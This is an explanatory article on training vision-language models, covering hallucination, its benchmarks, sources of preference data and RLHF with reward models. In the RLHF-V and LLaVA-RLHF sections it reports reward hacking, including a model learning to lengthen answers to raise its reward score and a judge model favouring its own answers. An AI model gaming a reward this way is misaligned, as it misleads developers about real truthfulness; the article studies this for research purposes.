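# Preference-based training of vision-language models: methods, practice, and effects on truthfulness and safety

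## How vision-language models are built and trained

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder, so that it can answer in text about pictures. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, or follow events in a video. Many papers call them multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). Developers first get the language model to accept images, then train it on example answers. Some go on to preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) adapted preference training from text-only chatbots, mainly to stop models from describing things that were not in the picture. Others have since used it for other purposes, including safety.

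### From image to answer

When a vision-language model receives a photograph of a plate of food with broccoli on it and the request "Describe this image," the photograph goes first to the image encoder, a neural network already trained on captioned pictures to match images with texts. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares and returns a vector, a list of numbers, for each square. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a test bed, the encoder returns 576 vectors (a grid of 24 by 24) of 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

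The language model cannot use these vectors yet because its own word vectors have a different length (5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* describes). A small network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors into the language model's format. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the operation as $H = W \cdot Z$, where $Z$ is the encoder's output, $W$ the matrix and $H$ the resulting visual tokens. Newer designs do somewhat more. Qwen3-VL, a model family that Alibaba released in late 2025, has a two-layer projector that also merges each two-by-two block of squares into one token, which cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a shortcut that sends features from three depths of the encoder straight into the first three layers of the language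 model.

After the projector, an image is just more context. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the image vectors in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL as sitting in the language model's input like the embedding of any other token. The model processes the visual tokens and the words of the request together, computes a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the answer and starts again. Each step draws from

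$$p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y_t$ the next word piece and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer that already exists.

Both the encoder and the language model can introduce errors. The encoder may lose visual information that the language model cannot recover, because the language model has no access to the pixels. *PLANE* (2026) cites earlier findings that encoders of the common CLIP type concentrate on the main objects and ignore details. The language model can also make errors because the preceding words, $y_{<t}$, are a strong clue to the next word regardless of what the image shows.

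The broccoli photograph is a real case of the latter. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) reported that a captioning system described it as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," although there was no fork. To find the source of the error, they ran two further models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and its predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other predicted the last word of the caption from the preceding words alone, and it ranked "fork" first. The fork is a *hallucination*, a statement about the image that the image does not support. The expectation behind it is the *language prior*, which comes from the text regardless of the image.

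That captioning system was tiny by present standards, but larger models also invent objects. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined what four newer models invented in photographs from COCO, a public collection with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. Roughly half of the invented objects in an image were among the ten most frequent in the collection, which developers had used to build much of the training data. *DreamRealm* (November 2026), by a team at Alibaba, still described models as prone to hallucination when the right answer depends on subtle visual details.

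*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of hallucination: a wrong or nonexistent object, a wrong attribute (colour, number, material), and a wrong relation between objects that are present. Omissions mostly do not count, on the ground that people mind a false statement more than a missing one. This convention is reasonable, but it makes it easy for a model to look truthful by saying little.

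### The order of training

Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that already work separately. The first stage, image-text alignment, trains the two to work together. Liu and colleagues froze both and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. The Qwen3-VL team did the same with about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. It then unfroze everything and trained on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens of images, video and plain text. Small research models such as LLaVA are trained without this second stage.

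Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to questions and instructions. LLaVA used 158,000 examples, while Qwen3-VL used about 1.2 million, of which a third had no image. A developer may stop after SFT, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that most did. Otherwise preference training or some other form of reinforcement learning follows, usually on far less data. *LoopVL* (2026) reports 16.81 billion tokens of SFT data and about 6 million tokens of reinforcement learning data. Some developers vary this sequence. The Qwen3-VL team, for instance, put a text-only stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, in which smaller models learn from the outputs of stronger ones.

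### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

The SFT loss is the quantity that training drives down. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_m,\,x_u,\,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_m, x_u)$$

Here $x_m$ is the image, $x_u$ the user's instruction, $y$ the example answer with its $T$ word pieces, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers. The formula adds up a penalty for each piece of the example answer, based on the probability the model assigned to that piece given the image, the instruction and the preceding pieces. A probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

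The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the example answer $y$, for whatever reason and whether or not $y$ is true of the image. The formula also does not distinguish a false object from an unusual synonym, since both are word pieces that differ from the example. The training examples include no wrong answers labeled as wrong.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of what this can lead to in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. A strong model describes a picture of a room, including several small or distant things: a floor lamp at the back, something made of green glass, and a computer mouse beside a laptop. Suppose a weaker model trains on that description, but its encoder does not pick up the mouse. The loss still penalises it for assigning a low probability to the word "mouse". The model can lower the penalty only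 by learning that a mouse tends to follow a laptop, so it hallucinates a mouse in the next picture that shows a laptop without one. It learns to guess because the description, though accurate, includes details it cannot perceive.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues had a teacher model, Qwen3-VL-8B, write detailed descriptions of images, then fine-tuned a student, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 2,500 to 10,000 of them. On POPE, a test of yes/no questions about objects, the teacher scored 88.91 and the student scored 85.87 before fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned student scored lower than that, and more data lowered the score further. The fine-tuned students also invented more objects in their descriptions. The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training only on long descriptions might also make a model worse at yes/no questions, and longer descriptions leave more room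 for mistakes. The experiment also tested only one student model, an old one. But training on a stronger model's answers is still current practice. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes SFT answers that a stronger internal model wrote.

Plainly false examples do more direct harm. Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write LLaVA's training answers. They gave it captions and object coordinates instead of the image, and asked it to write as if it were looking at the image. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, remark that training models on text that does not match the image is "essentially teaching them to hallucinate". They add that developers often crop training images at random for variety, which can remove an object that the example answer mentions.

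SFT on good examples can reduce hallucination. Yu and colleagues also found a significant reduction after further fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of short questions with human answers. But SFT may leave errors to correct even when developers filter the data carefully. The Qwen3-VL team filtered its SFT answers with models that score, among other things, whether an answer uses the image correctly, yet it still used reinforcement learning later to make the model "unlearn" false expectations from SFT. The tasks for this were counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clocks.

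### Preferences and checkable answers

Unlike SFT, preference training uses comparisons between answers, usually in the form of preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same image and question, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected) by a person or another model. Sun and colleagues give the example of a picture of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and a question about the rider's gender. "No one is riding the motorcycle" would be the chosen answer. "The person riding the motorcycle in the image is a man", which their model said after SFT alone, would be the rejected one. Training on this pair lowers the probability of the second answer relative to the first, which directly discourages the false assumption that there is a rider. The comparison may train a separate scoring model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or change the vision-language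 model directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, see such comparisons as mainly useful when absolute correctness is hard to define but people can readily say which answer they prefer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not need preference judgements. The model answers a question with a known solution, such as a geometry problem or the number of chairs in a photograph, and a rule checks its answer against that solution. These rewards are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they don't suit tasks without a single correct answer, such as describing a plate of broccoli.

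The same reinforcement learning algorithm can use scores based on preferences or on automatic checks, so saying that a developer "used reinforcement learning" does not show whether preferences played any part. Qwen3-VL was trained with both kinds of score. One phase used rules or running code to check answers to about 30,000 queries. A second added a reward for helpfulness, factual accuracy and style on open-ended questions, with other models as judges. The judges graded each answer against a reference answer, so their scores fall somewhere between a preference and a check.

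### Measuring hallucination

Researchers need to count hallucinations to tell whether any of this training works, but the commonly used counts are narrower than you would expect from their names.

**CHAIR**, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, compares the objects in a description with those in the picture. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{descriptions with an invented object}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

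One caption in the CHAIR paper describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contains no bench. One of the three objects is invented, so the caption scores 0.33 on the per-object measure and 1 on the per-caption measure. CHAIR covers only the 80 COCO categories and does not detect wrong colours, numbers or positions. It is also very sensitive to length. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average answer grew from 64 to 91 words and the share of answers with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Because a model can improve its score by saying less, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

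**Object HalBench** applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) uses 300 image-prompt pairs with images from COCO, words the prompt in eight ways to make the results more stable, and uses a GPT model to identify the objects in each description. Papers usually report the share of responses with at least one invented object and the share of object mentions that are invented. The benchmark still covers only 80 object categories and does not detect errors in attributes or relations.

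**AMBER** combines descriptions with a separate set of yes/no questions. For the descriptions, *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) lists the two CHAIR-like rates and a third that comes close to measuring the language prior, which is the share of mentioned objects that are absent but easy to imagine in the scene. The scoring discards every noun outside AMBER's own object list before counting, so invented objects that are not on the list are not penalized. Wrong attributes in a description are not counted either. Some papers run only the description half, so two AMBER results may have little in common.

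**POPE**, from Li and colleagues, asks the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of having it describe the image. There are six questions for each of 500 images, and half of the questions are about absent objects. These objects are chosen at random, because they are common across the image collection, or because they often appear alongside objects in the image. The last set is the hardest. The main score, F1, combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects it confirms. A model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7, and several models from 2023 scored about the same.

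POPE does not test whether a model gets the number, attributes or position of objects right. It is less clear whether its results predict what a model writes in long answers. Li and colleagues found that they did predict what a model writes, because InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects and none of them appeared in its captions. But InstructBLIP's captions elsewhere in their paper average about eight words, which leaves little room for invented objects. When Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe an image in detail, the description included a clock that wasn't there, yet the model correctly answered "No" when asked whether the image contained one. They then asked about each invented object in the captions for 500 images and deleted those for which the model now answered "No". This lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 49% to 36%. They asked only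 about objects they already knew to be invented, so it is unknown how many real objects the same check would delete. A model can therefore score well on POPE and still often invent objects in long answers.

**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has the broadest content but probably the least reliable scoring. It has 96 open questions, twelve for each of eight types, including counting, relations and questions with a false premise. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 6, and anything below 3 counts as a hallucination (*ReWEIGH the Evidence*, 2026). The grader gets a list of the objects in the image and a human reference answer, but not the image itself, so it can mark a true detail as false if neither one mentions it. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports a manual check of cases from its own experiments, in which its authors disagreed with about 20% of the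 scores. In the RLHF-V work, Yu and colleagues replaced the automatic hallucination rate with human assessment. Papers also use different graders, GPT-4 at first and GPT-4.1 mini in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*. With only 96 questions, one changed verdict moves the hallucination rate by about a percentage point.

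## Where the preference judgements come from

People can supply the judgement in a preference pair by ranking or correcting answers, or a model can judge the answers instead. Some researchers do without a judge by taking a good answer and deliberately making a worse version of it. These methods differ greatly in cost, and also in what a model can learn from each pair.

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes a picture of two men in a small boat. Suppose a model describes it as follows: "Two men are in a small boat. One is rowing and the other is standing with a fishing pole. There is a television on the boat." Everything is true except the fishing pole, which probably comes from the language prior, since people in small boats often fish.

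### People rank whole answers

The most direct way to collect preference judgements is to ask a person to rank several answers to the same question. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale than earlier human-labelled collections, most of which had fewer than 10,000 samples. The team started with more than 10 million samples, grouped them by image similarity and drew from every group, which left 29,997 questions. Short questions made up 84% of the original image questions, so the team cut their share to about half and raised the share of questions that need a long answer from 12% to 40%. About 2,000 of the final questions concern safety and 4,200 concern video.

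Strong models of the time then answered the questions, giving four answers to each image question (from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two large open models) and three to each video question. Annotators scored every answer on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and ranked the answers overall. Any two answers with different ranks form a pair, so a question with four answers can yield up to six pairs. The dataset contains more than 120,000 pairs.

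The annotation took more than 50 people two months, and eight specialists checked their work. A question with a long answer took more than eight minutes on average according to the paper's main text, or six according to its appendix. Even at six minutes each, the 9,575 long image questions add up to more than 950 hours.

A ranking gives no preference pair when the answers are tied. To keep these questions, Zhang and colleagues had annotators supply the missing half of the pair. When all the answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one to serve as the chosen answer. When all were equally good, the annotator put a deliberate mistake into one of them to make a rejected answer. Some pairs in this collection of human preferences therefore include an answer that a person wrote or altered.

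In the boat example, suppose a second model writes only "Two men are in a boat on the water." This is correct but leaves out the rowing and the television. An annotator could reasonably prefer either answer, and the preference applies to the whole answer. If the annotator prefers the fuller description, training makes the invented fishing pole more likely along with the true details, and if the annotator prefers the short one, training makes the television less likely along with the fishing pole. These side effects may cancel out over thousands of pairs, but this is an inefficient way to teach a model not to invent objects.

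### People correct the wrong words

The RLHF-V team made the same complaint in more formal terms. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and an inferior answer as

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

where $Y_p$ is what people actually prefer, such as truthfulness, $Y_s$ is any shallow feature that happens to go with it, such as a favourite word, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. A model should learn only $Y_p$. If it learns $Y_s$ instead, the result is reward hacking, and $Y_n$ simply means that training needs more data. The team also found that annotators usually could not agree on how to rank long answers with different strengths and flaws.

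To solve this, annotators corrected the answer. In the boat example, an annotator would delete only "with a fishing pole". The original becomes the rejected answer and the corrected version becomes the chosen one. Since the two differ by only those four words, the television and the general style can't affect the outcome. The training method also gives the corrected words extra weight.

The dataset has only about 1,400 prompts. The answers came from Muffin, the model the team wanted to improve, and average 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes for 10%, so more than half of the corrections concern errors that a metric that checks only objects, such as CHAIR, would miss.

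The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the paper's abstract is relative and covers only objects. In a test of 146 answers checked by hand, the share with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, or from 49 answers to 32. The share with an error of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about a quarter. Supervised fine-tuning on the VQAv2 questions alone achieved half of this second reduction, bringing the share down to 65.1% without preference data. It did not reduce object errors (34.3%), so that improvement came from the corrections.

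Training also seems to need fewer corrections than rankings to reach a given hallucination rate. With only 200 corrected answers, Yu and colleagues reached about the same rate as with roughly ten times as many rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, the dataset of Sun and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected answers came from the model being trained, while the ranked ones came from a different model. This difference may matter a good deal, since training LLaVA on corrections of Muffin's mistakes lowered the hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms.

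A correction also gives the model less information than a ranking in one respect, because the annotators removed false statements but did not reward an answer for being useful or for mentioning the television at all.

### A stronger model gives the scores

Human judgement is slow, so researchers tried using a better model to judge answers instead. For *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) collected 80,000 instructions about images, from everyday photographs to medical images, and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. The team averaged the three ratings, paired the answers to each instruction and dropped pairs with tied scores. They called the dataset VLFeedback and the model they trained on it Silkie.

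Averaging the three ratings can favour an inaccurate description over a correct one. If GPT-4V gives the fishing-pole description 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and gives the short, correct one 2, 5 and 5, the fishing-pole description wins by 4.33 to 4. Ethics ratings have little effect on such comparisons, because most of the twelve models averaged around 4.8 on ethics. The helpfulness and faithfulness ratings also had very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that looking helpful raised an answer's faithfulness rating.

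GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models in the pool. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70, while the next best model got 3.98. It was probably the best of the twelve, but the team acknowledges that it may also favour detailed answers and answers that resemble its own. One experiment suggests that the ratings reflect more than this bias. When the team ignored the ratings and always marked GPT-4V's answer as chosen, the trained model's score on MMHal-Bench fell from 2.89 to 2.81. Training on the actual ratings raised it from 2.89 to 3.02. Both changes are small, though, and were measured on a small test.

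To check GPT-4V's verdicts, three people compared answers in 100 pairs from the dataset. They agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average. Some of the disagreements arose because GPT-4V misread the image, which is unsurprising since the RLHF-V team found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of its own answers. Because GPT-4V has the same weakness as the models it judges, it will miss some of their mistakes.

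### An open model checks one claim at a time

GPT-4V was also expensive and closed. In *RLAIF-V*, a follow-up by much of the RLHF-V team, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to use open models that were little or no better than the one being trained. Such models judge whole descriptions poorly, so the team gave them an easier task.

First, the model in training answers the same question several times with identical settings and different random seeds. The answers therefore share a style and differ mainly in content. A language model then splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions. For the boat, the claims would include "One man is rowing" and "One man has a fishing pole." Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, and the judge model receives the question together with the image. If "no" comes out as more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. The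 score of the whole answer is

$$S = -\,n_{\text{rej}}$$

where $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of rejected claims. The description with the fishing pole would score −1. Another attempt with no rejected claims would score 0 and become the chosen answer.

The resulting signal lies between a ranking and a correction. The verdict still applies to the whole answer, so a true sentence about the television can be penalised because other claims in the answer are false. But an answer can lose only if the judge considers more of its claims false than its rival's, so a dull answer is at no disadvantage against a lively one. The score also doesn't count omissions, which favours answers that make few claims. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by dropping pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

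A model can usefully check its own work because, after inventing an object in a description, it will sometimes deny that the object is there when asked, as with Chen and colleagues' clock. In the RLAIF-V experiments, a 12-billion-parameter model called OmniLMM judged its own answers. The share of its descriptions with an invented object, measured on Object HalBench, fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. Its rate of errors of every kind, as assessed by people, fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, lower than GPT-4V's.

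After training on preference judgements from a larger open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, slightly below the judge's own rate of 12.6%. In a human check, the rate fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%. Hallucinations about everyday objects are evidently the easiest to remove. Collecting the data took 48 hours on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, and training took another six hours.

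Most of the benefit depends on splitting the answers into claims. When the team asked the same open judge for one overall score per answer, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and training on them left the hallucination rate almost unchanged at 53.1%. With claim-by-claim checks, agreement was 96.7% and the rate fell to 20.6%. The agreement measure is lenient, because it counts a pair as correct if people found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties also pass. But the same rule applied to both methods, and the gap between them is large.

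### Manufactured mistakes

POVID, a method from Zhou and colleagues, makes existing answers worse on purpose, so the researchers already know which version is better. They took 17,000 answers from LLaVA's supervised fine-tuning data as the chosen ones, then had GPT-4V rewrite each one with plausible mistakes. It added objects that often appear with those in the picture, or got objects' relations or attributes wrong. For a picture of a boat, for example, it wrote that the men had fishing poles.

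The second part of POVID deliberately causes the model to make mistakes during training. It adds noise to the image, so that the model has to rely more on its language prior, and has the model predict each word of the answer again. Each prediction continues from the preceding words of the chosen answer, so the two versions stay close to each other. In the paper's example, the text mentions a knife and the next object should be a plate. With moderate noise, the model gives "fork" a higher probability than "plate". With too much noise, it predicts "pixel", which describes the noisy image but is not useful for training.

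POVID's weak point is its chosen answers, which nobody checked again even though the model that wrote them had no access to the images. If one of these answers contains an error, POVID trains the vision-language model to prefer that answer.

In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that directly corrupting answers or images is too crude and produces hallucinations that a model would not naturally make. To create the rejected answer, their method takes an answer from a stronger model and blanks out words for objects, attributes or relations. It then finds a similar picture in the training set and has a model fill in the blanks from that picture. A description of a boat might thus gain a fishing pole that is actually in a photograph of a different boat. If the new answer is too similar in meaning to the original, the method tries the next picture.

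This is an ingenious way to make believable mistakes, but there is little evidence that they help. Xing and colleagues combined the pairs with an additional loss that compares the two images. On POPE, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by 0.06 to 0.51 points, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 for ordinary DPO on the same pairs. A newer LLaVA model gained up to 1.7 points with the extra loss and at most 0.1 without it, so most of the larger gains came from the loss rather than the pairs. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that the trained models sometimes did worse than the originals on general tasks.

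POVID has also had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.4% over other preference methods. But in the RLAIF-V comparison, the POVID model still invented objects in 48.1% of its Object HalBench descriptions, against 54.5% for the original LLaVA-1.5, and the human check found no improvement (67.8% against 67.1%). Those numbers come from a paper on a competing method, but the POPE scores in the RE-ALIGN paper also show little change, with POVID within a tenth of a point of the original model.

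Some researchers now create images instead of answers. *LPOI* (2025) gradually hides the most important object in a picture, which turns an ordinary preference pair into a ranked list of images without further annotation. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (June 2026) describes a pipeline that builds preference pairs using visual cues and synthetic images. The model trains on the original picture alone, so it does not need the cues or synthetic images when people use it.

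### The dispute over human and machine judges

Zhang and colleagues justify their two months of annotation by arguing that models miss the fine visual differences that separate good answers from nearly good ones. In one of their examples, a geometry question asks for the length of a line without giving enough information to calculate it. Two models gave an answer anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked one of these wrong answers first. The human annotators noticed that the question had no solution. In another example, the relevant detail was not in the picture, and the machine judge again favoured an answer that made something up. The team adds that long answers often differ only in small errors, which even skilled people need minutes to find.

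Their own measurements support only part of this. GPT-4o's judgements matched the human rankings on 74% of the 170 pairs compared. Agreement was 56% for short answers, barely better than chance, and 95% for long answers, even though machines were supposed to fail on long answers full of subtle errors. Each category had only ten questions, so neither figure is very reliable. The test also counts the human ranking as correct by definition, so it cannot show how often two people would have disagreed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to how well a current model could judge.

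Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers, ranked by reward models, and got far worse results than from training on the human-labelled pairs. The comparison isn't decisive, because the human-labelled answers came from other, mostly much larger models, so the quality of the answers changed along with the judge.

Supporters of machine feedback argue mainly that it scales. Li and colleagues trained the same model on RLHF-V's human corrections and on an equally small sample of GPT-4V's ratings. The human data reduced hallucination more on MMHal-Bench, where the GPT-4V data made little difference. However, the human data lowered scores on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language ability, and on the reasoning half of MME, a similar test. The GPT-4V data improved scores on MM-Vet and the perception half of MME. The team attributes the lower scores to the narrow scope of the human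 data, which they say results from the time annotation takes. This is a fair point about 1,400 prompts on hallucination, but MM-RLHF has since shown that human annotation can cover charts, mathematics, video and safety if it is funded.

The most striking result in favour of machine judgements comes from the RLAIF-V paper. Using the prompts from RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 once on the human corrections and once on new pairs labelled by machine. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 28.5% with the human data and 10.1% with the machine data. When they kept the machine-labelled pairs but used the human-corrected answers as the chosen ones, the rate rose to 25.7%, even though those answers were more accurate. They suspect that the model learned superficial patterns introduced by the human text. They also point out that the RLHF-V annotators had corrected answers from a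 few other models, whose mistakes had little in common with LLaVA-1.5's. So the experiment mostly shows that a model learns best from its own mistakes.

Settling the matter would take an experiment in which people and a machine judge the same answers and a model is then trained on each set of judgements. None of these experiments does this. The evidence suggests that the task matters at least as much as the judge. People struggled to rank long answers but could correct them well, and an open model that was nearly useless at scoring whole descriptions did well on single claims. Even the RLAIF-V team did not trust GPT-4V to grade answers by looking at the picture, because it often got the existence and number of objects wrong. For their own benchmark, they had a text-only model grade answers against descriptions that averaged 706 words and that people had corrected and extended.

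Human and machine judgements can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues plan to have annotators work alongside a reward model to reduce the cost. In the RLAIF-V experiments, adding the human corrections from RLHF-V to the machine-labelled pairs reduced hallucination more than the machine-labelled pairs did alone.

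## Reward models and reinforcement learning from preferences

A preference pair compares only two answers, and a model in use will write many others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore first train a reward model on the pairs so that it can score answers nobody has judged. They then have the vision-language model write new answers and train it to favor those that score well.

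### From pairs to scores

A reward model is usually a vision-language model with a different output. Sun and colleagues used the LLaVA architecture and added a linear layer that turns the vector for the last token of an answer into a single number. The model reads the image $v$, the question $q$ and the answer $y$, and returns a score $r(v,q,y)$. The training data contain no correct scores, only pairs, so the loss depends on the gap between the two answers:

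$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(v,q,y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the annotator chose the boat description without the fishing pole, and the reward model gives that description 1.2 and the one with the pole 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model estimates the probability of the annotator's choice as $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training changes the model more on pairs it gets wrong.

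The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across questions. Scores can only be used to rank answers to the same question.

The reward model receives the image as input, but the loss doesn't require the model to use it. If annotators mostly chose the longer answer, a model that measured only length would also predict their choices well.

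### From scores to a better model

For the second step, Sun and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for text chatbots. The vision-language model receives an image and a question and samples an answer, and the reward model scores it. PPO then makes the answer more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The expectation comes from a further network, the value model, which learns to predict scores. The difference between the actual and the expected result is the advantage, $A_t$, and for each word piece PPO maximises

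$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the word piece under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled the answer. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, the model gains nothing by making a good word piece more than 20% likelier before it samples fresh answers.

Clipping limits each update, but thousands of small updates can still carry the model towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and maximise

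$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(v,q,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models are. If the trained model finds an answer 20 times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.9. The penalty doesn't depend on why the model drifted, so learning to leave out the fishing pole can incur as large a penalty as learning to ramble.

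PPO is awkward to run because it needs four models at once (the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model). Sun and colleagues fitted all four onto one GPU by training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The advantage of PPO is that the model learns from answers it has just generated, and so from its own mistakes.

### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues' LLaVA-RLHF was, as far as they knew, the first vision-language model to be trained this way successfully. They held back part of LLaVA's training conversations and had their fine-tuned model write new final answers for 10,000 of them. From each pair of answers, crowdworkers picked the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if there was no difference. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

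For reinforcement learning, they used another 50,000 LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They kept only the first question of each conversation, because the later questions followed GPT-4's answers, which might already contain hallucinations.

The first experiments went wrong because the reward model had started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and had the same trouble connecting words with pictures. It missed hallucinations because it couldn't reliably check an answer against the image, for example to see whether there was really a fishing pole in the boat. The model in training also learned to raise its score by writing longer answers.

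Sun and colleagues' remedy, "factually augmented" RLHF, supplements the image with factual text, either five captions or, for multiple-choice questions, three explanations. The reward model receives this text both when training on the comparisons and when scoring new answers. The method also penalizes length and, when a question has a known correct answer, wrong choices.

The vision-language model itself doesn't get the captions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) illustrates why this matters, though it used rewards for correct answers instead of preferences. A model with captions in its prompt earned almost the full reward within 30 training steps but did not learn the visual skill.

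The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-Bench is a conversation test in which GPT-4 rates answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
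| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Factually augmented RLHF, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing to GPT-4 but no more truthful, even with a larger reward model. Only the augmented version improved on MMHal-Bench, by 0.3 points on a six-point scale. The comparison doesn't separate the captions from the two penalties, so it is unclear how much the captions helped. Better fine-tuning data had already raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 1.8, a larger gain than RLHF's. The 13-billion-parameter model gained more, including 2.6 points on MMBench.

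The examples that Sun and colleagues chose to display are also less impressive than they might seem. In one, the model is asked about the gender of the rider on the parked motorcycle, which has no rider. The trained model notes that the motorcycle is parked and no longer answers "a man", but it then explains at length that the rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary. In another, the model is asked where a photograph was taken and names George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to Houston, which has two large airports, so the slogan alone does not show which one it is.

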